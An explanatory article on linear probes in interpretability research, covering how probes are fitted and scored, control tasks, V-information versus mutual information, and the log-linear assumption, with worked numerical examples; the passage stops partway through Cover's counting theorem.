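# Linear probes: testing whether a concept can be recovered from a neural network's representations

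## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for a concept to be recoverable?

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether a chosen property of the network's input can be recovered from that activity. The network does not change while they train the probe. The probe only multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Researchers have used linear probes on image classifiers and language models to look for properties as different as a word's part of speech and a place's latitude.

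A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These numbers are the network's activations. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input x is the representation of x at that layer, written h(x). It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and in a large language model it has thousands of dimensions. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its input.

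None of the entries comes with a label, so people have to supply the labels. In this line of research, a concept is a property of inputs that people can label. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a cat that meows for dinner. Its words are labeled determiner, noun, verb, preposition and noun, and the probe has to predict each label from the vector that the language model computes for that word.

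### A probe experiment, step by step

The experimenter first chooses a layer and a position. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether language models hold information about the authorship of a text, takes the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and repeats the experiment at every layer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead averages the vectors over all tokens in the model's response. A concept may be recoverable at one layer or position and not at another, so a probe result applies only to the layer and positions tested.

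Next, the experimenter runs labelled inputs through the network with its weights frozen and stores the resulting vectors. Storing them saves a lot of time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 images a second through one network but could read 6,000 a second back from disk.

The labelled vectors are then split into a training set for fitting the probe and a test set for scoring it. When a representation has more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so a good score on the training set is weak evidence that the concept is recoverable. If passages from one book are in both sets, the probe may score well on the test set by picking up that book's vocabulary, so *Represented but misread* keeps whole groups of sources out of the training set. Researchers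 also commonly standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training set.

For a concept with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns the representation into a probability that the concept applies (y = 1):

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each dimension of h, and b is a constant. The score z = w·h + b can be any number, and the function σ maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. This treats z as the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the concept applies and the probability that it does not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A score of zero means even odds, and the probe usually answers "yes" when the score is above zero.

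Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the training set. With p for the predicted probability, the loss on one example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.70 of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The loss is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Most experimenters add a penalty proportional to the squared length of w (L2 regularisation), which discourages the large weights that a probe needs to memorise its training examples. For concepts with more than two values, each value gets its own weight vector and constant, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

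Some concepts are quantities, such as a latitude or a date. The standard probe for these is ridge regression, which predicts the number w·h + b directly. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus the same kind of penalty:

Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The experimenter sets λ, the strength of the penalty, in advance or by trying several values on part of the training data. Choosing λ, the layer or any other setting by its score on the test set would inflate the result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which fits 7,744 probe classifiers, fixes its settings beforehand and reports every layer instead of picking the best one.

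### Scores and chance levels

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the probe labels correctly. It should be compared with the accuracy expected from chance, which is 0.5 for two equally common labels and about 0.11 for nine. The second figure is the baseline for the nine-way probe in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), whose task is to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations. When some labels are more common than others, always guessing the most common one gives a higher baseline. If 90 per cent of the statements in a test set are true, always answering "true" gives an accuracy of 0.9.

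AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not have this weakness. The curve plots the rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve*, a teaching note on predicting heart disease, explains the area more simply. Among all pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, it is the proportion in which the patient with the disease has the higher predicted probability. Random guessing gives 0.5 however rare the disease is, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

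When the concept is a quantity, probes are usually scored with R², which is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. The best possible score is 1.0, and always guessing the mean scores 0.0, according to the documentation for *r2_score* in the Python library scikit-learn. R² can be negative, because a probe can do worse on unseen inputs than guessing the mean would.

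A made-up example with only two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the concept is "this text is in French" and training has produced the weights w = (2, −1) and the constant b = −1. The probe gives the following results for five held-out texts.

| Text | Representation (h₁, h₂) | True language | Score 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Probability of French | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | French | 4 | 0.98 | French |
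| B | (3, 2) | French | 3 | 0.95 | French |
| C | (1, 0) | French | 1 | 0.73 | French |
| D | (0, 1) | English | −2 | 0.12 | English |
| E | (2, 1) | English | 2 | 0.88 | French |

On a graph, the probe is the line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1, with "French" on one side and "English" on the other. It gets four of the five texts right, an accuracy of 0.8. Always answering "French" would give 0.6. The French text has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one French and one English text (all except C and E), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

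### Recoverable by which predictors?

No other choice of weights would let a linear probe classify all five texts correctly. Text E lies exactly halfway between B and C, so its score under any linear probe is the average of theirs, and a probe that labels both of them French must label E French too. A predictor that can also use the squares of h₁ and h₂ can separate the languages, because its boundary can be an ellipse that encloses D and E and leaves the three French texts outside. Five points are far too few to tell whether the ellipse would work on new texts, but they are enough to show that whether the language can be predicted from this representation depends on the kind of predictor allowed.

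Whether a concept is recoverable therefore depends on which family of predictors is allowed. Given a stated family, a concept is recoverable from a representation if some predictor in the family can predict it from the representation on unseen inputs. The experimenter states how well it must predict. A concept is linearly decodable if a linear probe can recover it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use intercepted encrypted messages to illustrate how the usefulness of information depends on the reader's computing power. In classical information theory, the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are nearly worthless to a reader without that power. Xu and colleagues measure usable information as V-information, where V is a family of predictors.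 V-information is how much the lowest prediction loss achievable within V falls when the predictors can use the representation. For linear regression with squared error, it equals the best achievable R² multiplied by the variance of the target.

A similar idea motivated Alain and Bengio's linear probes, the first on deep image networks. Classifiers trained on fixed word vectors came slightly earlier, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces them to two papers from 2015. Alain and Bengio started from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no layer can add information about the label that was missing from the previous layer. They argued that depth is still useful because layers make information easier to use. As an illustration, they compared a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of an image file, which contains more information but wouldn't help a person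 notice the lion in time to escape.

To measure this, they fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer and trained it to predict the same categories as the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, probe error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.77 halfway through and 0.31 after the last of sixteen blocks. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Probe error also fell smoothly through the layers of Inception v3, another image classifier.

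These comparisons somewhat favored the later layers. To keep the ResNet-50 probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into one number, so the probes had three features per image at the input and 2,048 at the end. The number of features doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the probes' error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks that each had 1,024 channels. The probes also helped find faults. In a 128-layer network made deliberately too deep, with a shortcut past the first half, they showed that the first half carried no useful signal after training, even though the network as a whole had learned its task.

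### Present, decodable, used

Three claims about a network and a concept are easy to confuse: that the representation contains information about the concept, that this information is linearly decodable, and that the network uses it. According to Davies and Khakzar, much probing work rests on the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. Belinkov found that early researchers interpreted probe scores similarly, taking low accuracy as a sign that the property was absent and high accuracy sometimes as a clue to how the model did its task.

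Presence is the weakest of the three claims. It requires only that some predictor, however complicated, could do better with the representation than without it, and the encrypted messages meet that standard. Linear decodability implies presence, but not the reverse, so a low probe score does not rule presence out. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* has an example from arithmetic. Its probes predicted the carries in a calculation well, but no single linear probe reliably recovered the eventual result digit at the end of the prompt. That result is compatible with two explanations. The model may not have worked the digit out by that point, or the digit may have been present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

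Recovering a concept with a probe does not show that the network uses the concept, because the experimenter fits the probe after training and the probe plays no part in the network's own computation. The arithmetic study does not take its good results on carries as evidence that the decoded direction controls the model's answer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, each model had one of six hidden concepts, and a linear probe could often tell which one almost perfectly. Yet in some of the same conditions, when the experimenters applied the model's own output layer to the activations, the word for the concept did not rank high. So a probe may recover a concept even when the model is not about to output the word for it. This does not prove that the concept goes unused, because later layers might still draw on it in some other way.

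The linear representation hypothesis, the best-known general claim in this area, has the same ambiguity. It holds that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in the space of activations. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature uses "represent" without distinguishing between forming a representation (the step from input to activations) and using it (the step from activations to output). They also argue that the hypothesis is testable only for a specific model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

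Under their definition, a feature is linearly represented at a layer if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an average loss below a stated tolerance. This is a precise version of linear decodability, and a probe can test it directly. It is a weaker condition than the word "direction" may suggest. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) stress in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a concept can be linearly decodable while accounting for only a small part of the variation in the activations. To show that the model uses a feature, Lee and colleagues require an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the representation and checks whether the output changes to match. With the carries, that would mean altering the activations so that the probe's answer flips from "carry" to "no carry", and checking whether the model writes down a different sum.

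## Why use one linear predictor instead of the most accurate one?

A linear probe is rarely the most accurate predictor an experimenter could train. A small neural network trained on the same activations can use every pattern a linear probe can, and many more. Researchers often choose the linear probe anyway, mainly because a more powerful probe may itself compute the concept that they want to find in the network being studied.

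### A powerful probe can compute the concept itself

With enough labelled sentences, a powerful probe could learn to identify each word's part of speech from the text alone, as ordinary tagging software does. Its high accuracy would be no evidence about a network's representation, because the probe never used one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, given enough labelled examples, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input.

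Large language models seem to keep all of their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. They proved that, with probability one over the random initial weights, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position. This remains true after any finite number of training steps. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two alike at any layer they examined. So a powerful enough probe could in principle recover any property of the prompt, whatever the network had done with it.

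Most researchers also use only linear maps when they test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction to linear maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm. With nonlinear maps, they achieved a perfect match on a grammatical task even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

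### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to test how much a probe can learn by itself. They took sentences from the Penn Treebank, where each word is hand-labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If they drew "determiner" for "cat", then "cat" was a determiner in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

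Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on representations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. MLPs are small neural networks that, in their simplest form, apply a linear map, set negative results to zero and apply a second linear map.

| Probe | Real tags (% correct) | Random tags (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
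| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from the MLP's own capacity rather than from finding more grammar in ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot, getting 71.2 per cent of the random tags right. Shrinking the MLP made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

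The two probes also made different errors. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP itself combined two separate clues in the vector, one for proper nouns and one for plural endings. The linear probe was less able to combine them and made the mistake less often.

The results were less favourable to simple probes on a harder task, identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe, a bilinear one that scored each pair of words with a single weight matrix, reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, against 92.3 for an MLP. The MLP did even better on the control task, at 93.0, so its selectivity was negative. But Hewitt and Liang accepted that the bilinear probe might be unable to recover some information about syntax, and that an MLP with tuned settings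 could then be the better choice.

Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

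Researchers still use the method and adapt it to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

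### The case for the most accurate probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected both the control task and the preference for simple probes. They observed that a lookup table is close to ideal for the control task, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

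*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different doubt. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps a probe learn random labels, so accuracy on the control task doesn't measure the probe's own capacity alone.

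Pimentel and colleagues' main argument starts from what they think probing should measure, the mutual information between a representation and a concept. Write H(y) for the entropy of the concept, which is the lowest average loss that a predictor can achieve if it knows only how common each label is. Write H(y | h) for the lowest loss that any predictor can achieve after seeing the representation. The mutual information is the difference:

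I(y; h) = H(y) − H(y | h)

No experimenter can compute H(y | h) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label for each vector. An experimenter can measure a probe's cross-entropy loss, which has three parts, in a decomposition that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits to Zhu and Rudzicz:

probe's loss = H(y) − I(y; h) + approximation error

The approximation error is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

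I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − probe's loss

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits and their probe's loss was 0.23 bits. The difference, 3.38 bits, is a lower bound on the information the representation held about the tags, up to sampling error. A worse probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have given a bound of 3.11 bits, which is also true but less informative. To estimate mutual information, the experimenter should therefore use the probe with the lowest loss on unseen data, however complex it is. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

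The same reasoning leads to an awkward conclusion about layers. By the data processing inequality, the theorem from which Alain and Bengio also started, a representation computed from an input x cannot hold more information about a concept than x does. If different inputs always get different representations, it cannot hold less either, because some function h⁻¹ recovers the input:

I(y; x) ≥ I(y; h(x)) ≥ I(y; h⁻¹(h(x))) = I(y; x)

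The first and last terms are equal, so all of them are. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that representations are unique in this way, and Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved it for decoder-only transformers. Every complete layer of such a model would therefore contain the same amount of information about any given concept, however good the model is. A perfect probe for part-of-speech tags would measure how well a text determines its tags, which is a fact about language and would be the same for every lossless model.

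Measuring how well the most accurate predictor could recover a concept from each layer is still informative in two cases. First, many image networks discard information between layers, so the best possible accuracy can fall with depth, though it can never rise. Second, a probe usually sees the vector at one position, not the whole layer. Before a transformer has mixed in any context, its vector for "love" is the same in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", although the word is a noun in both and the subject only in the first. Later layers bring in information from the other words, so the information at a single position can grow with depth.

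Pimentel and colleagues measured that kind of growth in eleven languages. They compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In principle, BERT's vector determines the word and therefore the fastText vector, so it cannot hold less information. But for part-of-speech tags, the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages. In the other six they were slightly lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish, even though every estimate came from the best of 50 trained probes. The researchers attributed this to limited training data. They had tried to measure the information present but instead measured what their probes could learn to extract, and they ended by calling for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

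### Usable information

In a footnote, they named the V-information of Xu and colleagues as a possible definition. Its formula is that of mutual information, with the predictors limited to the family V:

H_V(y | h) = the lowest average loss, −log f[h](y), over all predictors f in V

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y | ∅) − H_V(y | h)

Here f[h](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label when given h, and ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. Xu and colleagues require that every predictor in V has a counterpart that ignores its input, so providing h never raises the lowest achievable loss.

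Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose an activation h is −1 for texts about unusually cold weather, 0 for normal weather and 1 for unusually hot weather. Half of the texts are about normal weather and a quarter about each extreme. The concept is "the weather is unusual". Since h determines whether the concept applies, it holds one bit of mutual information about it. But a linear probe's log-odds are w·h + b, so any nonzero w that lowers the loss on hot texts raises it by more on cold ones. The best linear probe therefore sets w = 0 and gives every text a probability of 0.5. Its loss is one bit, the same as without the activation, so the V-information for linear probes is zero.

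Now suppose the next layer computes max(h, 0) + max(−h, 0). The result is 1 for both extremes and 0 for normal weather, so a linear probe can predict the concept perfectly, and the V-information rises from zero to one bit. The layer has added no mutual information and has lost some, because its output no longer separates hot from cold. It has only made existing information easier to use, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is why the rise in V-information does not break the data processing inequality.

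The two sides of the dispute are measuring different forms of V-information. Pimentel and colleagues wanted mutual information, which equals V-information when V contains every possible predictor. Alain and Bengio were trying to track V-information from layer to layer with V limited to linear predictors. Pimentel and colleagues' advice still applies within that family, so the experimenter should find the best linear probe available. A badly trained one underestimates linear V-information, just as a weak probe underestimates mutual information.

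*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how an experimenter can go wrong by confusing the two quantities. The models generate human movement by removing noise step by step, and at each step they compute an estimate of the finished motion from their activations and the noisy input. Ghorbani trained linear probes to predict how well balanced the final motion would be. A fifth of the way through the denoising process, a probe on the best layer of one model reached an R² of 0.838, while a probe on the model's own estimate reached 0.723. The activations therefore seemed to contain information about balance that the estimate lacked.

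Ghorbani then pooled the data and chose the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors for the estimate and for the layer. The estimate now scored 0.889 and the layer 0.863, and a predictor given both did no better than one given the estimate alone. Most of the "hidden" knowledge had been in the estimate, in a form that a linear probe could not use. The one clear exception was the rate at which jumping bodies fall, where adding the layers raised the R² by about 0.08 early in the process.

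Comparing a predictor that uses the estimate alone with one that uses both the estimate and the layer is a form of conditional probing, which measures the V-information that a layer adds to a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the work introducing this method found that deeper layers of language models add more information about part of speech to plain word vectors than separate scores had suggested. A deeper layer may lose some information about the current word's identity while gaining information about context, and the loss lowers its separate score.

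### Why linear predictors in particular?

V-information works with any family of predictors, so choosing a linear one needs its own argument. The usual argument is that the rest of the network also starts by taking weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer computes w·h + b and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. If a linear probe can recover a concept, one such neuron could compute the same score using the probe's weights. For this reason, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes linearly decodable information as easy, in principle, for later layers to decode. The output layer of a language model is even more restricted. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) notes that this layer computes each token's score from the final representation by an affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant.

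*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on PatchTST, a transformer that predicts time series and ends in a linear output layer. For properties such as volatility, the MLP probes were already close to their peak accuracy at the embedding, the first step, which turns the raw series into vectors. The linear probes improved later, at the feed-forward step, where the network puts the information into a form that its output layer can use. An experimenter using only MLP probes would have missed this step, because the MLPs could do the conversion themselves.

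This argument is limited because later layers not only take weighted sums but also apply activation functions, normalise vectors and multiply activations together in attention. In the weather example, two neurons and a sum were enough to make the concept recoverable by a linear probe. So a network may well use information that is not linearly decodable at the layer under test. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures something close to this by applying a language model's output layer to an intermediate vector, both directly and after a small trained MLP has corrected the vector. If the corrected vector gives much higher accuracy, this suggests that the information is there but needs a nonlinear step before the output layer can use it. Lee and colleagues add that theories based on the output layer cover only the last representation, so they do not justify linear probes at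 earlier layers.

Some information is present in a form that no layer could plausibly use. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the vectors at one layer. At each position in turn, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of its 20-token test prompts, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that problems like this have one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Success with a "probe" that needs to run the whole network many times is little evidence of what the next layer can do with the same vector.

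### Practical advantages

Linear probes also need fewer labels. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) looks for signs of misconceptions in the activations of frozen language models. Its MLP probes scored lower than its linear probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024 in F1 (which runs from 0 to 1), and never scored higher by more than 0.012. The MLPs may have overfit, since there were only 565 examples, and more data might still reveal nonlinear structure. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of a V-information estimate. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. Mutual information, by contrast, is known to be hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions.

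Fitting is also simpler, because the loss is convex. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) points out that linear regression even has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on an optimiser. An MLP's score depends on its size, its starting weights and when training stops. A more flexible probe also sometimes does worse. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of how an image-and-text model represents spatial relations, an MLP scored below logistic regression when both received only a list of the words in each caption.

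The same study shows why simple probes make layers easier to compare. The MLP did better than the linear probe in the early layers, but it extracted about as much there as it did from the list of words alone. Its advantage was gone by the tenth layer. Its early success probably came from the MLP's own computation on the words, not the model's. A linear probe adds little computation of its own, and it has the same number of weights at every layer of the same width. Other researchers keep the larger probes and account for their complexity, for example by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, as Voita and Titov (2020) do in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, or by reporting scores for probes of increasing size. Lee and Kondor give a mathematical reason to choose linear probes by proving that they belong to the only family of simple probes that stays the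 same under any affine change of coordinates.

A linear probe tests whether one weighted sum of a layer's activations is enough to predict a concept. When the score rises between two layers, the computation between them has probably made the concept easier to use. If the score is low, a more powerful probe is the right tool for finding out whether the concept is present at all.

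## What does the log-linear assumption say, and what does it give a statistical test?

A low score from a linear probe is hard to interpret, because the concept may be absent from the representation or may be there in a form that the probe cannot read. The log-linear assumption rules out the second possibility. It holds that the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the representation, plus a constant:

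log [P(y = 1 | h) / P(y = 0 | h)] = w·h + b

The right-hand side is the score of a logistic regression probe, which an experimenter can fit to any labelled vectors, whether or not the assumption is true. The assumption is true of the data if, for some w and b, the formula gives the true probability of the concept at every h.

Under the log-linear assumption, adding a given vector to a representation always multiplies the odds by the same factor. If a step triples the odds, it raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second identical step raises it to 0.9.

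The log-linear assumption is stronger than the claim that the best boundary between the classes is flat. Suppose an activation x clusters around 1 for true statements and around −1 for false ones, and its density falls off as e^(−distance) on either side of each centre. The log-odds of "true" are then 2x between −1 and 1, but stay at 2 or −2 outside that range. The best classifier splits the line at zero, so a linear probe can match its accuracy of 82 per cent even though the assumption is false. The probe's probabilities will be wrong, because its log-odds keep changing with x where the actual log-odds are constant.

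For a concept with several values, the assumption takes the softmax form:

P(y = k | h) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j·h + b_j)

The denominators cancel in the ratio of two values' probabilities, so the log-odds of value k against value j are (w_k − w_j)·h + (b_k − b_j). Adding the same vector to every weight vector changes no probability, so only the differences between weight vectors matter. Statisticians therefore often set one value's weights to zero, as *ℓ₁-penalized Multinomial Regression* (2023) does in a study of dementia subtypes. With two values, this reduces to the first formula.

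### A case where the assumption holds exactly

Suppose that the representations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution. The two classes have different means, μ₁ and μ₀, but the same covariance matrix S, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Write π₁ and π₀ for the shares of inputs in each class. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the log of the ratio of the two densities plus the log of the ratio of the two shares:

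log-odds = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term hᵀS⁻¹h twice, with opposite signs. The two cancel because the classes share S, and everything left is linear in h:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = −½(μ₁ + μ₀)·w + log(π₁/π₀)

Suppose a single activation x has a mean of 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative examples, with a variance of 1 in each class, and the classes are equally common. Then w = 2 and b = 0, so the log-odds are 2x. At x = 0.5 the log-odds are 1, which gives a probability of 0.73 that the example is positive. The best rule answers "yes" when x is above zero. It fails on a positive example only when x is more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The error rate for negative examples is the same by symmetry, so the accuracy is 84 per cent.

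With more dimensions, S⁻¹ can give a large weight to an activation that carries no information about the concept by itself. Suppose a second activation has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, and its noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in the first. The formula then gives w ≈ (5.6, −4.4). The second weight is large and negative because subtracting the second activation cancels much of the noise in the first, which raises accuracy from 84 to 95 per cent. A large weight in a probe is therefore weak evidence that the activation it multiplies encodes the concept.

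The log-linear assumption restricts only the ratio between the two classes' densities. Real activations are rarely exactly Gaussian, and the assumption does not require them to be.

### What follows when it holds

If the assumption is true, the family of logistic probes contains the true probability function. The cross-entropy loss is convex whether or not the assumption holds, but when it does, the minimum over the whole population is at the true w and b. As the number of examples n grows with the number of dimensions fixed, the fitted weights approach the true ones. Their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n and become approximately Gaussian. Classical standard errors and p-values rely on both properties. The probe also becomes calibrated, so about 80 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8 have the concept.

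Linear V-information is the reduction in loss that a linear probe can get from the representation. Under the log-linear assumption, it equals mutual information, because no predictor can have a lower loss than the true probabilities. In the example with log-odds of 2x, both are about 0.49 bits out of a possible 1.

This equality makes a negative result meaningful. Xu and colleagues proved that for any family of predictors, V-information is zero when the representation and the concept are independent. The converse holds under the log-linear assumption, though not in general. If the representation holds any information about the concept, w cannot be zero, and the best linear probe must have a lower loss than a constant guess. A held-out score at chance is then evidence that the concept is absent, provided the experimenter had enough data to find w and detect its effect.

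The score must also respond to small changes in probability. Suppose that only a tenth of the inputs have the concept, and the means are 0.25 and −0.25 with a variance of 1. The probability of the concept then almost never passes one half, so the best probe predicts "no" nearly every time and its accuracy is 0.90, the same as always predicting "no". Its AUROC, however, is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for chance. Cross-entropy also detects the signal.

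### What happens when it fails

Now give both classes a mean of 0, with a variance of 1 for inputs without the concept and 4 for inputs with it. The squared terms no longer cancel:

log-odds = (3/8)x² − log 2

The concept is more likely when x is far from zero in either direction. As in the weather example in the previous section, a logistic probe's log-odds are linear in x and can't rise in both directions, so its best weight is zero. With unlimited data it gives every input a probability of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its V-information is zero, although x and the concept share about 0.13 bits of mutual information. A probe that also receives x² recovers the formula above. It answers "yes" when x is more than 1.36 from zero and is right about 66 per cent of the time.

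Part of the poor result comes from the logistic loss rather than the straight boundary. Predicting "yes" whenever x is above 1.36 is also a linear rule, and it is right 58 per cent of the time. Logistic regression does not produce this rule because no logistic curve over x has a lower cross-entropy than a constant 0.5.

Calibration does not reveal the failure either, because the probe gives every input a probability of 0.5 and half of the inputs have the concept. The experimenter has to try a richer predictor, such as one with squared terms. But a full set of squares and products for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million terms, so many researchers use an MLP instead. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether language models would answer medical questions correctly. With one way of splitting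 the data, an MLP was significantly better than the linear probe in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style. When the test set contained only facts absent from training, the MLP's average gain over the linear probe was 0.037 in AUROC. This suggests that the linear probes missed only a little of the signal.

A probe whose assumption is false still converges to something definite. *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect* (2026) shows that the fitted weights approach those that minimise

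the average over h of KL( true P(y | h) ‖ probe's P(y | h) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. Its average is the approximation error from the previous section. The probe therefore returns the best log-linear approximation to the true probabilities. *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) credits the general theorem to a 1982 paper by White, and *ℓ₁-penalized Multinomial Regression* extends the analysis to several classes and many dimensions.

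The best approximation can change with the selection of inputs, because the average is taken over the inputs in the dataset. In the last example, the probe would learn a positive weight if the data contained only positive values of x, and a negative weight if they contained only negative values. When the assumption is true, selecting inputs by their representations does not change the best approximation, because the same w and b are correct everywhere. Refitting a probe on different regions of the data is therefore a rough check of the assumption, if each region has enough examples.

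Only negative results depend on the assumption. If a probe reliably beats chance on new inputs, the representation must hold information about the concept, whether or not the true log-odds are linear in the representation.

### How many examples a linear probe can memorise

So far the examples have assumed unlimited data, but probing studies often have fewer labelled examples than dimensions. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how easily a linear probe can fit such a dataset. It counts the labellings of N points that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. The points must be in general position, which for d dimensions means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. With a bias term, the number is

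C = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

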